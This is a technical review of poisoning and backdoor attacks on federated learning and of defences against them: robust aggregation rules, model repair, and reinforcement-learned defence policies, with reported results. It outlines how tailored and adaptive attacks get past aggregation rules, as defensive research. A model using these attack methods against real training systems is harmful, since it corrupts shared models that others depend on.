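# Learned defence policies against poisoning attacks in federated learning

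## How federated learning is poisoned and how servers defend it

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. Each client, such as a phone, hospital or bank, computes a change to the model from its own records and sends only that change to a central server, which combines the clients' changes into one. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced and named the method with phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is good training material but often too private or too bulky to upload. Google has since used it for next-word prediction on its Android keyboard, and *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) also lists credit-risk prediction at WeBank and a drug-discovery project shared by more than ten pharmaceutical companies.

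The server cannot check how a client produced its update. A client can therefore damage the shared model by sending a corrupted update or training on corrupted data, which is called a poisoning attack. Servers usually protect themselves with an aggregation rule, a function that combines updates and discounts suspicious ones. An engineer picks the rule and its settings before training, and they stay the same throughout. Newer work replaces this fixed rule with a defence policy, which maps what the server observes in a round to the defence it applies in that round. The server learns the policy beforehand by trial and error against simulated attacks. These policies mostly choose, tune or mix existing defences.

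### One round of training

Training runs in rounds, often hundreds of them. In round t the server picks some of the clients and sends them the current model w(t), which is a long list of numbers (the parameters). Each chosen client runs one or more steps of stochastic gradient descent on its own data: it nudges the parameters in whatever direction lowers the model's error on a small batch of examples. It then returns an update gᵢ. The server merges the updates and moves the model:

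w(t+1) = w(t) − η · Aggr(g₁, …, gₙ)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and Aggr is the aggregation rule. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) write the round this way in *Meta Stackelberg Game*, one of the main attempts at a learned defence policy. Cao and colleagues define an update as the client's model minus the shared one, so they add it where Li and colleagues subtract it, but the formulas are otherwise the same.

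The server usually receives updates from only some of the clients in each round. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, put a realistic phone network at ten million clients or more, with 100 to 1,000 taking part in a round. The number of malicious clients taking part can therefore change from round to round even if the total in the network stays the same. If 10 out of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples 10 at random each round, on average one of the sampled clients is malicious, but about a third of rounds contain none.

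The original aggregation rule, federated averaging or FedAvg, is a weighted mean in which each client counts in proportion to its data:

Aggr = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) · gᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of examples client i holds and N is the total. FedAvg is only safe if every client is honest. McMahan and colleagues set corrupted updates aside as beyond the scope of their work. A year later Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved how much rests on that omission: under any rule that takes a fixed weighted sum of the updates, one malicious client can make the result any vector it likes. ("Byzantine" is the computer-science term for a participant that may behave arbitrarily.) The proof takes a line. A client that knows the other updates subtracts their contribution from the result it wants and divides by its own weight.

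For example, a model might have a single parameter and five clients of equal weight. Four honest clients send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and the fifth sends −10. The mean is −1.2, so the parameter moves in the negative direction even though four of the five clients sent positive updates.

### What attackers aim at

An untargeted attack tries to lower the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor attack makes the model misclassify inputs that carry a chosen trigger, such as a small logo in the corner of a photograph, without lowering overall accuracy. Li and colleagues measured both under plain FedAvg on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. Accuracy averaged about 71% with no attack and fell to 14% under an untargeted attack, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Under a backdoor attack it was still 71%, but the model gave the attacker's label to every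 triggered image. Sun and colleagues point out that backdoors are harder to notice, because any test will show a fall in accuracy, but the people running the server usually don't know which trigger to test for.

Attackers also differ in what they tamper with. In data poisoning, a malicious client alters its training examples, for instance by changing their labels, and then trains normally. In model poisoning, the client alters the update it sends to the server. Cao and colleagues note that the server can treat any data-poisoning attack as model poisoning, because it receives only updates. Model poisoning is generally more damaging. For example, averaging dilutes a backdoor, but a client that writes its own update can enlarge that update to compensate.

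Finally, an attack can be adaptive or non-adaptive. An adaptive attack adjusts to the defence in use or to the state of training, while a non-adaptive attack follows a strategy fixed in advance, whatever the server does.

A handful of attacks recur throughout the work on learned defences, nearly always under abbreviations:

- IPM (inner product manipulation), from *Fall of Empires* (2019), is untargeted and aims to turn the combined update against the true direction of improvement.
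- LMP (local model poisoning) is untargeted and aims to push the shared model as far as possible opposite to the direction it would take without the attack.
- EB is Li and colleagues' abbreviation for an attack by Bhagoji and colleagues, which aims at errors on chosen inputs while the model keeps working elsewhere.
- BFL, from *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), aims to plant a backdoor in the shared model.
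- DBA (distributed backdoor attack) has the same aim but divides the trigger among several malicious clients.
- RL is an untargeted, adaptive attack that a reinforcement-learning algorithm has trained to do the most damage over the whole run.
- BRL is the backdoor counterpart of RL, also adaptive.

Li and colleagues class IPM, LMP, BFL and DBA as non-adaptive, but that label is a little imprecise for LMP. Its designers built it as a framework that an attacker can optimise against any given aggregation rule, and Cao and colleagues used it to construct what they call adaptive attacks on their own defence. When a paper reports success against LMP, it is worth checking which rule the attack was optimised for.

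### Aggregation rules that tolerate some malicious clients

With the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the middle of the clients' values for each parameter instead of their mean. The trimmed mean discards the k largest and k smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. The −10 in the toy case has almost no influence on either result. The median is 1.0, and the trimmed mean, with one value dropped at each end, is (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0) / 3, or about 0.97.

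Both rules need an honest majority, and the trimmed mean also needs k to be at least the number of malicious clients, which the server has to guess. Their guarantees ask for more. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, assumed that all honest data come from a single distribution and that the gradients vary only within limits. Suppose there are m clients with n examples each, and a fraction α of the clients is malicious. For well-behaved (strongly convex) problems, Yin and colleagues showed that no method can get its error below the order of

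α/√n + 1/√(nm)

and that the trimmed mean attains this, up to logarithmic factors. The median carries an extra term of order 1/n. The part of the error due to malicious clients, α/√n, shrinks as each client holds more data, because honest updates then bunch together and leave less room for a plausible lie.

Krum, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues, selects one client's update and discards the others. For each update it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 closest other updates, where n is now the number of clients and f the largest number that might be malicious:

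score(i) = Σ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖², over the n − f − 2 updates gⱼ nearest to gᵢ

Krum returns the update with the lowest score. In the toy case, with n = 5 and f = 1, it compares each update with its two nearest neighbours. The two updates of 1.0 score 0.01, the 0.9 and the 1.1 score 0.02, and the −10 scores about 240, so Krum returns 1.0. If the score included all the other updates instead of only the nearest ones, a few malicious clients could send extreme values that move the centre of the group far away, and Krum would select another malicious update placed at that false centre. Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n. It also requires that honest updates be independent draws from one distribution, correct on average, and with a spread that is small compared with the gradient.

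Norm clipping works on the length of an update and ignores its direction. The server picks a bound M and shrinks any longer update to that length:

gᵢ → gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖ / M)

It then averages as usual. With M = 2, the −10 becomes −2 and the mean rises from −1.2 to 0.4, which is in the right direction but less than half the size of the honest step. This works even if honest clients' updates differ from one another, provided they seldom exceed M.

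How well clipping stops backdoors depends heavily on the bound M. Sun and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits from 3,383 writers, with 30 clients in each round, one of them malicious. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. A bound of 3 suppressed the backdoor with almost no loss on the main task, while a bound of 5 was enough only when the server also added a little random noise. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* reports that the combination of tight clipping and heavy noise that defeated the backdoor also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task. The two results need not conflict, since clipping harms accuracy much more when the bound is well below the honest lengths than when it is just above them. Sun and colleagues gave no method for choosing the bound. They left open the problem of learning bounds and noise levels, a task close to that of a defence policy.

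FLTrust, from Cao and colleagues, gives the server evidence of its own. The server collects a small clean dataset, the root data, of perhaps 100 examples, and in every round computes its own update g₀ from it. Each client then gets a trust score equal to the cosine of the angle between its update and the server's, with negative values set to zero:

TSᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀))

The server rescales every update to the length of g₀ and takes the average weighted by trust:

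Aggr = Σᵢ TSᵢ · (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ / Σᵢ TSᵢ

In one dimension, the cosine depends only on whether two updates have the same sign. If the server's own update is 1.0, the client that sent −10 gets zero trust, the other four get full trust, and the result is 1.0. The server no longer needs an honest majority of clients. Cao and colleagues report a 4% error rate on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 60% of clients malicious and colluding, the same error as FedAvg without any attack. The defence depends instead on the root data, which must be free of poison and must not differ too much from the clients' data. Collecting root data can be routine work. Google, for instance, has employees type on its keyboard.

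All these rules require the server to see individual updates, or at least their lengths and the distances between them. This is hard to reconcile with secure aggregation, a family of cryptographic protocols that protect clients' privacy by revealing only the combined update. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) describes robustness and privacy as contradictory in nature, and its compromise still lets the server learn distances between updates.

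### Repairs to the trained model

Other defences act on the model rather than on the updates. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units (neurons), each of which produces a number, its activation. NeuroClip, as Li and colleagues call a method from Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, puts a ceiling on each activation:

h → min(h, z)

with a separate ceiling z for each neuron. The idea is that a trigger takes hold by driving some activations unusually high. Wang and colleagues choose the ceilings with the help of a few clean examples, so that ordinary inputs still get the right label, and leave the network's parameters untouched. *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (2023) adds a direct penalty on how far any input can push one class's score above the rest.

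Pruning is a blunter method in which the defender removes neurons that the backdoor seems to depend on, typically judging by their activations. This fits a conjecture, mentioned by Sun and colleagues, that backdoors use the spare capacity of a large network. If so, removing that capacity should barely affect performance on ordinary inputs.

Neither method assumes anything about how honest clients behave, though the defender needs a way to check whether the model still handles ordinary inputs correctly. Neither can repair a model that an untargeted attack has ruined, because such a model has no separate response to a trigger that could be removed. They also leave the course of training unchanged. In Li and colleagues' system, the server repairs a copy of the model at the end of each round to see how well the defence is working, then continues training from the unrepaired version. Clients get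 the repaired model only after the last round or when they leave.

### When honest clients look like outliers

Most of the guarantees above depend on honest clients holding similar data, which statisticians call i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). Real clients seldom hold such data. McMahan and colleagues included non-i.i.d. data in their definition of the problem because the data on a phone reflect one person's habits and so do not represent the whole population.

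This matters because a robust rule identifies malicious updates by how unusual they are. If the fifth client in the toy case were honest and sent −2.0 because it held a kind of example the other four lack, the fair average of all five would be 0.4. The median would still be 1.0 and Krum would still pick one of the majority, so the model would learn nothing from the client whose data would add the most. The server cannot distinguish this client from an attacker using the numbers alone. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) accordingly counts structural conditions alongside malicious actors among the threats to a model's performance.

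Egger and Bitar use a definition that shows how the damage scales. A rule is robust with constant κ if, whichever n − f clients turn out to be the honest ones,

‖Aggr − ḡ‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² over honest clients)

where ḡ is the mean of the honest updates. The permitted error grows with the honest clients' own disagreement. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that a slightly adapted Krum satisfies this with κ = 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)), which for five clients and one attacker comes to 8. With honest updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, the average squared deviation is 0.005, and the bound keeps the result within 0.2 of the honest mean. Now let the honest updates be 1.0, 3.0, −1.0 and 1.0. Their mean is still 1.0, but the bound only keeps the result within 4, which does not guarantee even the right sign. These are worst-case figures, and practice may be kinder. Still, no amount of extra data per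 client makes the problem go away if the clients' data really do differ. *Fixing by Mixing* proposes a partial remedy, which is to average each update with its nearest neighbours before applying the robust rule.

Experimenters usually create non-i.i.d. data artificially. Li and colleagues divide the clients into ten groups, one for each class of image. They send each image to the group for its class with probability q, and to each of the other nine groups with probability (1 − q)/9. At q = 0.1 the data are i.i.d. At their default of q = 0.5, half of all aeroplane pictures go to the aeroplane group and about 5.6% to each of the others. Real clients' data probably differ in less regular ways.

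### The server as a learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it act, scoring the results and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Here the server is the agent, and each step is one federated round.

The state is what the agent observes before acting. In Li and colleagues' system, it is the shared model, reduced to its last two hidden layers because the full set of parameters would be unmanageable. The action is what the agent does, and theirs is a set of three numbers: a limit on the length of updates, the share of values that the trimmed mean discards, and a setting for NeuroClip or pruning. The reward is the agent's score, which they define as the negative of the repaired model's loss (its average error), so a better model scores higher. In a real deployment, the server has to estimate this loss because it has no access to the clients' data.

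A policy is a function from states to actions, here a neural network that takes in the compressed model and outputs the three settings. Training looks for the policy with the highest total reward over the whole run, with later rounds counting slightly less. Li and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99 per round, so a reward 100 rounds away still carries 37% of its weight. A defence that loses some accuracy now can therefore still increase the total reward if it protects the model in later rounds.

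The standard mathematical model for such a problem is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. The update equation provides that rule as long as the attacker follows a fixed strategy. If the attacker reacts to the server, the problem becomes a game.

A bandit is a simpler model that, in its basic form, has no state. In each round, the agent tries one of a fixed set of options, such as Krum, the median or FLTrust, observes the reward, and gradually favours the options that have produced the highest rewards. This takes far less data to learn, but it doesn't account for how the rule chosen in one round changes the model that later rules must protect.

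Several of the systems train their policies with TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm for actions that vary continuously. TD3 learns two separate estimates of an action's long-run reward, uses the lower one, and updates the policy less often than the estimates.

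## Deciding whether a fixed rule is enough

A fixed rule is simpler to build and easier to analyse than a learned policy, so it is sensible to start with one. Its main weakness is that attackers can study it. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, note that an operator might publish the rule to win clients' trust. Whether this weakness matters in practice depends on how much the honest clients' data differ and how many clients an attacker can realistically control.

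### How attackers exploit a known rule

Attackers who know the rule can run a copy of it on their own computers. The clients they control hold some ordinary data, which the attackers can use to estimate what honest updates look like. They can then add different malicious updates to these estimates, run the rule, and keep the malicious update that does the most damage. They can repeat this as often as they like before sending anything to the server.

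For example, a server might use the coordinate-wise median to train a model with one parameter. Five honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so the median is 1.0. If two malicious clients then add very low values, the median falls to 0.9. Two values of 0.7 have the same effect as two of −1,000, so the attackers can send 0.7 and avoid standing out. The trimmed mean is also 0.9 if the server drops the two lowest and two highest values.

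Losing a tenth of one step is harmless, but the attackers can push the same way in every round. The parameter stops moving when the rule returns zero. If the honest updates keep the same spread, this happens while they still centre on 0.1, so training settles short of the point the honest clients would have reached, and extra rounds don't help. Attackers who pushed down in one round and up in the next would cancel much of their own effect. *PoisonedFL* (2024) treats this self-cancellation as a weakness of earlier attacks and keeps its malicious updates consistent from round to round.

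If the honest clients hold less similar data and send 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, their mean is still 1.0, but the same two attackers bring the median down to 0.5. The attackers still shift the median by only one place in the sorted list, but neighbouring values are now five times further apart. Krum does worse on these numbers. If both attackers send −0.5, Krum returns 0 and the parameter doesn't move. Krum selects the lowest honest update because the two malicious updates count as its close neighbours.

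A rule's performance on i.i.d. data is a poor guide to its performance when clients' data differ. Fang and colleagues found that error rates on handwritten digits rose as they made the clients' data less alike, except under their attack on Krum, where the rates fluctuated. They also note that attackers could do very little if all honest clients sent the same update.

### Attacks tailored to one rule

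Fang and colleagues introduced the attack that later papers call LMP. In each round, it works out the most damaging updates for the server's rule. Against Krum, the malicious clients send nearly identical updates, so that each has close neighbours and scores well. Against the trimmed mean and the median, the attackers use their own clean updates to estimate the mean and standard deviation of each parameter and guess which way it is about to move. They then send values three to four standard deviations from the mean, on the opposite side, which is usually just beyond the honest range. With 100 clients, the attackers guessed the direction correctly for 76% of the parameters of a neural network trained with the trimmed mean.

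Fang and colleagues tested fixed aggregation rules with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and with attackers who saw only their own clients' data. On MNIST, the error rate of a neural network rose from 11% to 75% under Krum, from 6% to 28% under the median, and from 6% to 14% under the trimmed mean. Sending random noise instead of tailored updates had almost no effect. The theoretical guarantees for these rules still held, because they only describe how the error scales with the amount of data. Bounds of 1/√n and 100/√n are of the same order, but the difference between them matters a great deal for a real model.

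The operators of such a system might not notice anything wrong. The training error kept falling until the model converged, so they would have seen no sudden rise that prompted them to return to an earlier version. Keeping the best model from the whole run didn't help much either, since Krum's error rate was still 69%.

Keeping the rule secret gives some protection, but Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) found in *Manipulating the Byzantine* that better attackers hardly need to know it. The evidence for secrecy comes from Fang and colleagues. On a simpler MNIST model, their attack built for Krum raised the error rate under the trimmed mean only from 12% to 15%. Their attack built for the trimmed mean didn't work on Krum, though it did transfer to the median. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's method starts from an estimate of the honest mean, picks a harmful direction, and searches for the longest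 step in that direction that gets past the rule. Attackers who don't know the rule stay within a small distance of the honest updates, since most robust rules depend on how far an update is from the others.

On CIFAR-10, with no access to honest clients' updates, the version of the attack tailored to the rule cut accuracy by 45.6 percentage points, and the version that didn't know the rule cut it by 44.5. The attack by Fang and colleagues cut it by 11.8 points in the same test. Hiding the rule therefore reduced the accuracy loss from the stronger attack by only about one point. These figures don't measure the effect of changing the rule unpredictably, which is different from hiding a fixed rule.

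Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also offer some of the best evidence in favour of fixed rules. Their divide-and-conquer rule finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes the clients that lie furthest along it. They then designed an attack specifically against this rule. It was the most damaging attack they found against the rule, yet on CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy by only 6.1 points, while the worst loss under earlier rules in that comparison was 36.8 points. So a fixed rule can work reasonably well even against an attacker who knows it and tailors the attack to it. However, this test used i.i.d. data, which the rule's guarantee also assumes. On the non-i.i.d. dataset, they report a substantial advantage over older rules when the attackers cannot see honest clients' updates.

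Attackers have continued to target newer defences in the same way. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) looks for weak points in particular robust aggregators and designs a customised attack for each.

### Attacks that plan over the whole run

The attacks of Fang and colleagues and of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr do as much damage as they can in the current round, without planning for later ones. In *Learning to Attack Federated Learning*, Li, Sun and Zheng (2022) trained an attacker to maximise the damage by the end of training. Later papers label this attack RL.

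The attack works in three stages, all during the real training. First, the malicious clients act normally while collecting successive versions of the shared model, and use the changes between versions to reconstruct rough examples of the clients' combined data, a technique called gradient inversion. Second, they build a simulator of the whole system, including the server's rule, and train an attack policy in it by reinforcement learning. Third, they use that policy on the real server, and can keep improving it as they attack.

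The attack policy's reward at each step is the increase in the model's loss since the previous step. Over the whole run, these rewards add up to the final loss minus the initial loss, because the intermediate losses cancel. An update that does little harm now is therefore worth sending if it makes the model easier to damage later. For large models, the policy can't directly choose the millions of numbers in an update, so it sets the parameters of a search for a harmful direction.

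Li, Sun and Zheng assume that the attackers know the aggregation rule, the learning rate, the number of clients, the fraction sampled in each round and the length of training. They don't assume access to honest clients' data, and the attack beat the older ones even when the attackers trained only on their own data. The simulator needs a good copy of the server's rule. A fixed rule is easy to copy, but if the defence changes during training, the attackers must also predict the changes. *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2023) applies the same approach to backdoors and reports success against defences that act during training and those that repair the model afterwards.

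Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning*, compared five fixed rules under four attacks, as baselines for a learned policy that outscored all of them. On CIFAR-10 they used 100 clients, of which 20 were malicious, and measured the accuracy of the shared model after 500 rounds:

| Fixed rule | EB | IPM | LMP | RL |
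|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.724 | 0.703 | 0.728 | 0.090 |
| Median | 0.448 | 0.731 | 0.102 | 0.090 |
| Clipped median | 0.709 | 0.736 | 0.605 | 0.115 |
| Norm clipping | 0.100 | 0.659 | 0.139 | 0.085 |
| FLTrust | 0.579 | 0.671 | 0.731 | 0.645 |

No rule is best in every column. Krum does best under EB, the clipped median (norm clipping followed by the median) under IPM, and FLTrust under LMP and RL. An operator therefore can't reliably choose the best rule without knowing which attack is coming. Krum does no better than guessing among ten classes under the RL attack, even though its results in the first three columns make it look like a good choice.

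Krum was the weakest of the three rules that Fang and colleagues attacked on MNIST, yet in this table it withstands LMP while the median collapses. This may be because the attack was tuned for the median or trimmed mean, a version that does not transfer to Krum. If so, 0.728 shows how Krum performs against an attack designed for another rule.

The RL column may be less precise than the others. All five of its values are multiples of 0.005, as they would be if they came from 200 test images, while the values in the other columns are not. With 200 images, FLTrust's 0.645 would be uncertain by about seven percentage points either way, but it would still be far above the other four values.

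FLTrust is the only rule in the table that uses root data, and its lead under the RL attack suggests that trusted data can help more than a cleverer way of comparing clients with one another. That lead is less dependable on the other datasets. Under the same attack, FLTrust scored 0.73 on i.i.d. MNIST, the best of the five rules. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues made the data non-i.i.d., its score fell to 0.44, below norm clipping's 0.49. On EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, it scored only 0.24, still the highest of any fixed rule. Krum had the largest drop between i.i.d. and non-i.i.d. MNIST, from 0.69 to 0.16.

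### Recent attacks

Newer attacks are mostly designed to look more like honest behaviour. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes several that match honest updates in length and direction or alter only the few parameters that matter most. It also considers malicious clients that decide in each round whether to attack or behave normally, which lets them build up trust and makes the number of corrupted updates vary. Any rule with a fixed threshold handles this variation poorly. A trimmed mean that discards 20 values at each end loses honest information in rounds with few corrupted updates, while one that discards five leaves the server vulnerable in rounds with many. Fang and colleagues had already noted that operators have a reason to trim too little, because heavier trimming slightly raises the error when nobody is attacking.

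*XFED* (2026) presents an attack on robust rules that needs no collusion between malicious clients. In Fed-ADR, the attack presented in *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), a central computer instead coordinates all the malicious clients. They send it their updates, and it generates several altered versions, using the same band of three to four standard deviations as Fang and colleagues. It then tries each version on a simulated copy of the server's defence. A version scores higher when the defence mistakes malicious clients for honest ones or the reverse, and lower when the defence catches attackers. The computer sends back the highest-scoring version and repeats the process in the next round.

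Shaaban and colleagues tested Fed-ADR mainly against MUD-HoG, a defence that uses clients' past updates to detect malicious ones. In the most severe MNIST result, accuracy fell from 92.62% to 9.22%. With 10% of clients malicious, accuracy fell from about 91% to 67% on MNIST and from 70% to 10% on CIFAR-10. The trimmed mean held up better than MUD-HoG at low proportions of malicious clients but deteriorated sharply at 15%. Above 30%, every defence in that comparison failed.

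Shaaban and colleagues' results on data skew are less clear-cut than the median example implies. With 20% of clients malicious, the model stayed at 10% accuracy in three of the four settings they tried and recovered to about 30% in the fourth, which had the most uneven data. They suggest that the wide variation among updates partly diluted the attack. Non-i.i.d. data give attackers more room in the worst case, but a particular attack may not be able to use it.

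Shaaban and colleagues also tested what happens when attackers guess the defence wrongly. They optimised the attack for MUD-HoG and ran it against other methods, with 20% of clients malicious. Accuracy fell to around 10% and stayed there under plain averaging, the trimmed mean and the FoolsGold defence. Krum failed at first, but accuracy began to recover around round 30 and eventually reached 60–70%. These results agree with Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's finding that secrecy is weak protection, though Krum's recovery shows that a wrong guess can still make the attack less effective.

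### What a proved bound covers

A proved bound holds against tailored and learned attacks as long as its assumptions hold. The robustness definition that Egger and Bitar use is called (b, κ)-robustness, where κ is its constant and b is the largest number of malicious clients (written f earlier). It requires the limit on the error to hold for every possible set of malicious updates, including any set chosen by an adaptive attacker. Egger and Bitar also allow the attackers to collude, know the whole protocol and see every client's data.

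This is an advantage over a policy that has only done well against the attacks in its training. A server can combine the two, however, by letting the policy choose among rules that all satisfy the definition for the same b. The result in every round then satisfies the definition too, with the largest of the rules' κ values, even if the policy chooses badly.

The permitted error still grows with the honest clients' disagreement, as the two median examples illustrate. The honest updates have an average squared deviation of 0.02 in the first example and 0.5 in the second, and the attackers cause squared errors of 0.01 and 0.25. The ratio is one half in both cases, so the median performed equally well by this measure, although the error before squaring was five times larger in the second. κ describes the rule, but the spread depends on the clients' data, which the operator usually has little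 control over.

The bound also applies to each round separately, so attackers can cause the maximum permitted error in the same direction every round. The harm to the final model depends on the learning problem.

Bounds of this kind also assume that b is less than half the number of clients taking part. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples ten per round. On average two of the ten are malicious, but in about 2.5% of rounds five or more are. In roughly 13 of every 500 rounds, then, no such bound applies. Larger samples make these rounds much rarer.

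Averaging each update with its nearest neighbours before applying the rule, the remedy from *Fixing by Mixing*, improves the guarantee in some cases. Egger and Bitar state that their version turns a constant κ into

8b/(n − b) · (κ + 1)

With 100 clients and one attacker, mixing lowers the adapted Krum's constant from about 6.1 to 0.6, but with 20 attackers it raises the constant from 8 to 18. The formula gives only an upper limit, so mixing may well help in practice even where the proved constant gets worse. Some popular rules have no proved constant, including Multi-Krum, which averages several of Krum's choices and which several privacy-preserving systems rely on.

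### How many clients can an attacker control?

Most of the alarming results above assume that attackers control at least 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that this is unrealistic for systems in commercial use. Two of the four authors were at Google Research, and the paper's main example is Google's keyboard, which has about a billion installations. An attacker would need to control 250 million Android devices to reach 25% of its clients.

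They put the realistic limit at 0.1% of clients for attackers who can only corrupt training data, and at 0.01% for those who can alter updates, which requires breaking into the device. Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000. They quote a price of about $25 per phone, so buying that many would cost $2.5 million, before paying anyone to keep the malicious software working. Attackers with that kind of access could probably make more money from stolen passwords or ad fraud. An insider at the app's developer might reach a much larger share of clients, but would probably also be able to control the server, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

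When only 0.01% to 0.1% of clients are malicious, they rarely take part in training. If the server samples 50 clients per round, about one round in 200 includes an attacker at 0.01%, and about one in 20 at 0.1%. The model has plenty of time to recover between those rounds.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested existing attacks and stronger ones of their own on three datasets. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when the share of malicious clients was realistic. In most settings, this was also true when 1% of clients were malicious. They also ran a 5,000-round test with 0.1% of clients altering their updates, to see whether slow poisoning would eventually succeed. Accuracy was unaffected with Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and fell by less than five points with norm clipping.

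The paper's case for using no defence is weaker. It calls plain averaging highly robust, but its introduction reports that accuracy on one dataset fell from 83.4% to 73.4% when 0.01% of clients altered their updates. Its results section puts the loss at only about two points. Either way, norm clipping adds almost no overhead, so there is little reason to omit it.

A more elaborate rule can do more harm than the attacks it is meant to stop. On non-i.i.d. CIFAR-10 data with no attackers present, Shejwalkar and colleagues measured 86.6% accuracy for plain averaging, norm clipping and the trimmed mean, but 46.9% for Krum. Krum-type rules also compare every pair of updates, which takes a great deal of computation when a round includes up to 5,000 clients.

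Systems with a few dozen institutional clients differ because one compromised hospital in a group of 20 is already 5% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider the risk of altered updates low there too, since the members have signed contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software. Their experiments don't test this judgement about incentives, which would carry less weight in a loose consortium of competitors.

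The critique is also limited to untargeted attacks, so it doesn't show that simple defences stop backdoors. Another limit is that it assumes the operator can keep out fake accounts. Fang and colleagues instead assume that an attacker can add enough fake devices to control a large share of the clients, though less than half. Each assumption may be right for different systems. A keyboard app can use the phone's operating system to confirm that a client is a genuine device, whereas a network that anyone may join has no such check. The newer attack results don't settle the disagreement, because Fed-ADR's tests start at 5% malicious clients and the comparison by Wang, Zhang and colleagues uses 20%.

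An operator can test whether a fixed rule is enough before training a learned policy. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr point out that an attacker who knows both the rule and the honest updates is unlikely in practice but useful for testing. The operator can simulate such an attacker against norm clipping or the trimmed mean, using client data that differ as much as the real clients' data and the largest malicious share that the system's identity checks would allow. The test should include an attack that plans over the whole run, because Krum passed three of the four columns in the CIFAR-10 table and failed only that one. It should also include a backdoor if anyone would have a reason to plant one in the application. If the attacks do little damage, a learned policy has little to improve. If they do a lot, root data is worth trying first, since collecting 100 clean examples is far less work than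 training a policy.

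## Choosing what the policy is trained to maximise: average case, worst case or equilibrium

Reinforcement learning maximises a single number, but a defence policy performs differently under each attack. The operator therefore has to choose whether to maximise the average result across attacks, the worst result, or the result expected once attackers have responded to the finished policy. These choices can lead to quite different defences.

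Even fixed defences show the effect. Li and colleagues tested five of them on CIFAR-10 under seven conditions: no attack, IPM, LMP, BFL, DBA, and two mixtures of an untargeted attack with a backdoor. For each condition they report the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs and its backdoor accuracy, which is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's label. When they tuned some of the defences by hand, they scored each setting by subtracting backdoor accuracy from ordinary accuracy. Applying that score to all their results gives this comparison:

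| Fixed defence | Lowest accuracy | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.11 | −0.03 | −0.51 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.62 | 0.12 | −0.36 |
| FLTrust | 0.68 | 0.15 | −0.31 |
| Clipped median | 0.48 | 0.12 | −0.15 |
| FLTrust with NeuroClip | 0.60 | 0.35 | −0.33 |

An operator who wanted the best worst-case accuracy would choose FLTrust, even though it failed to stop BFL on any triggered input. FLTrust with NeuroClip has the best average score, while the clipped median has the best worst-case score.

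A designer must define the reward before choosing between average and worst case. Li and colleagues define theirs using only the repaired model's loss on ordinary data, so training on it alone would do little to teach a policy to resist backdoors. But their experimental settings include a weight of 0.5 for "backdoor rewards", so training probably also scored the model on inputs containing the backdoor trigger.

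### One known attack, or an average over several

Let θ stand for the policy's parameters and ξ for the attack type, which covers the attackers' aim, their method and settings such as the trigger. J(θ, ξ) is the total reward the server can expect over a training run. If the server knows the attack and the attack is non-adaptive, the obvious objective is the best response to it:

max over θ of J(θ, ξ)

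If the attack is fixed, the defender's problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. The best response is the policy that solves it. No policy of the same form can do better against that attack, so the best response is a useful benchmark in tests. How well it works as a defence depends on how well the operator has guessed which attack will come.

An operator who is unsure can draw up an attack set, give each attack a probability, and maximise the expected reward:

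max over θ of E[J(θ, ξ)], with ξ drawn from Q

Q, also called the prior, lists the probability of each attack method. Li and colleagues suggest including every method reported so far and weighting each by how often it has appeared, but in their own training they sample attacks uniformly.

Past frequencies are a good guide only if attackers don't react to the defence, and the attacks in the previous section were designed to react to it. The problem with uniform sampling is that the weights depend on how the operator counts attacks. If a set holds IPM and LMP, each has a weight of one half. Adding three minor variants of IPM raises the total weight of IPM-like attacks to four fifths, although the threat hasn't changed.

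### Preparing for the worst attack

Worst-case training needs no prior. The operator looks for the policy whose lowest reward is as high as possible:

max over θ of min over ξ of J(θ, ξ)

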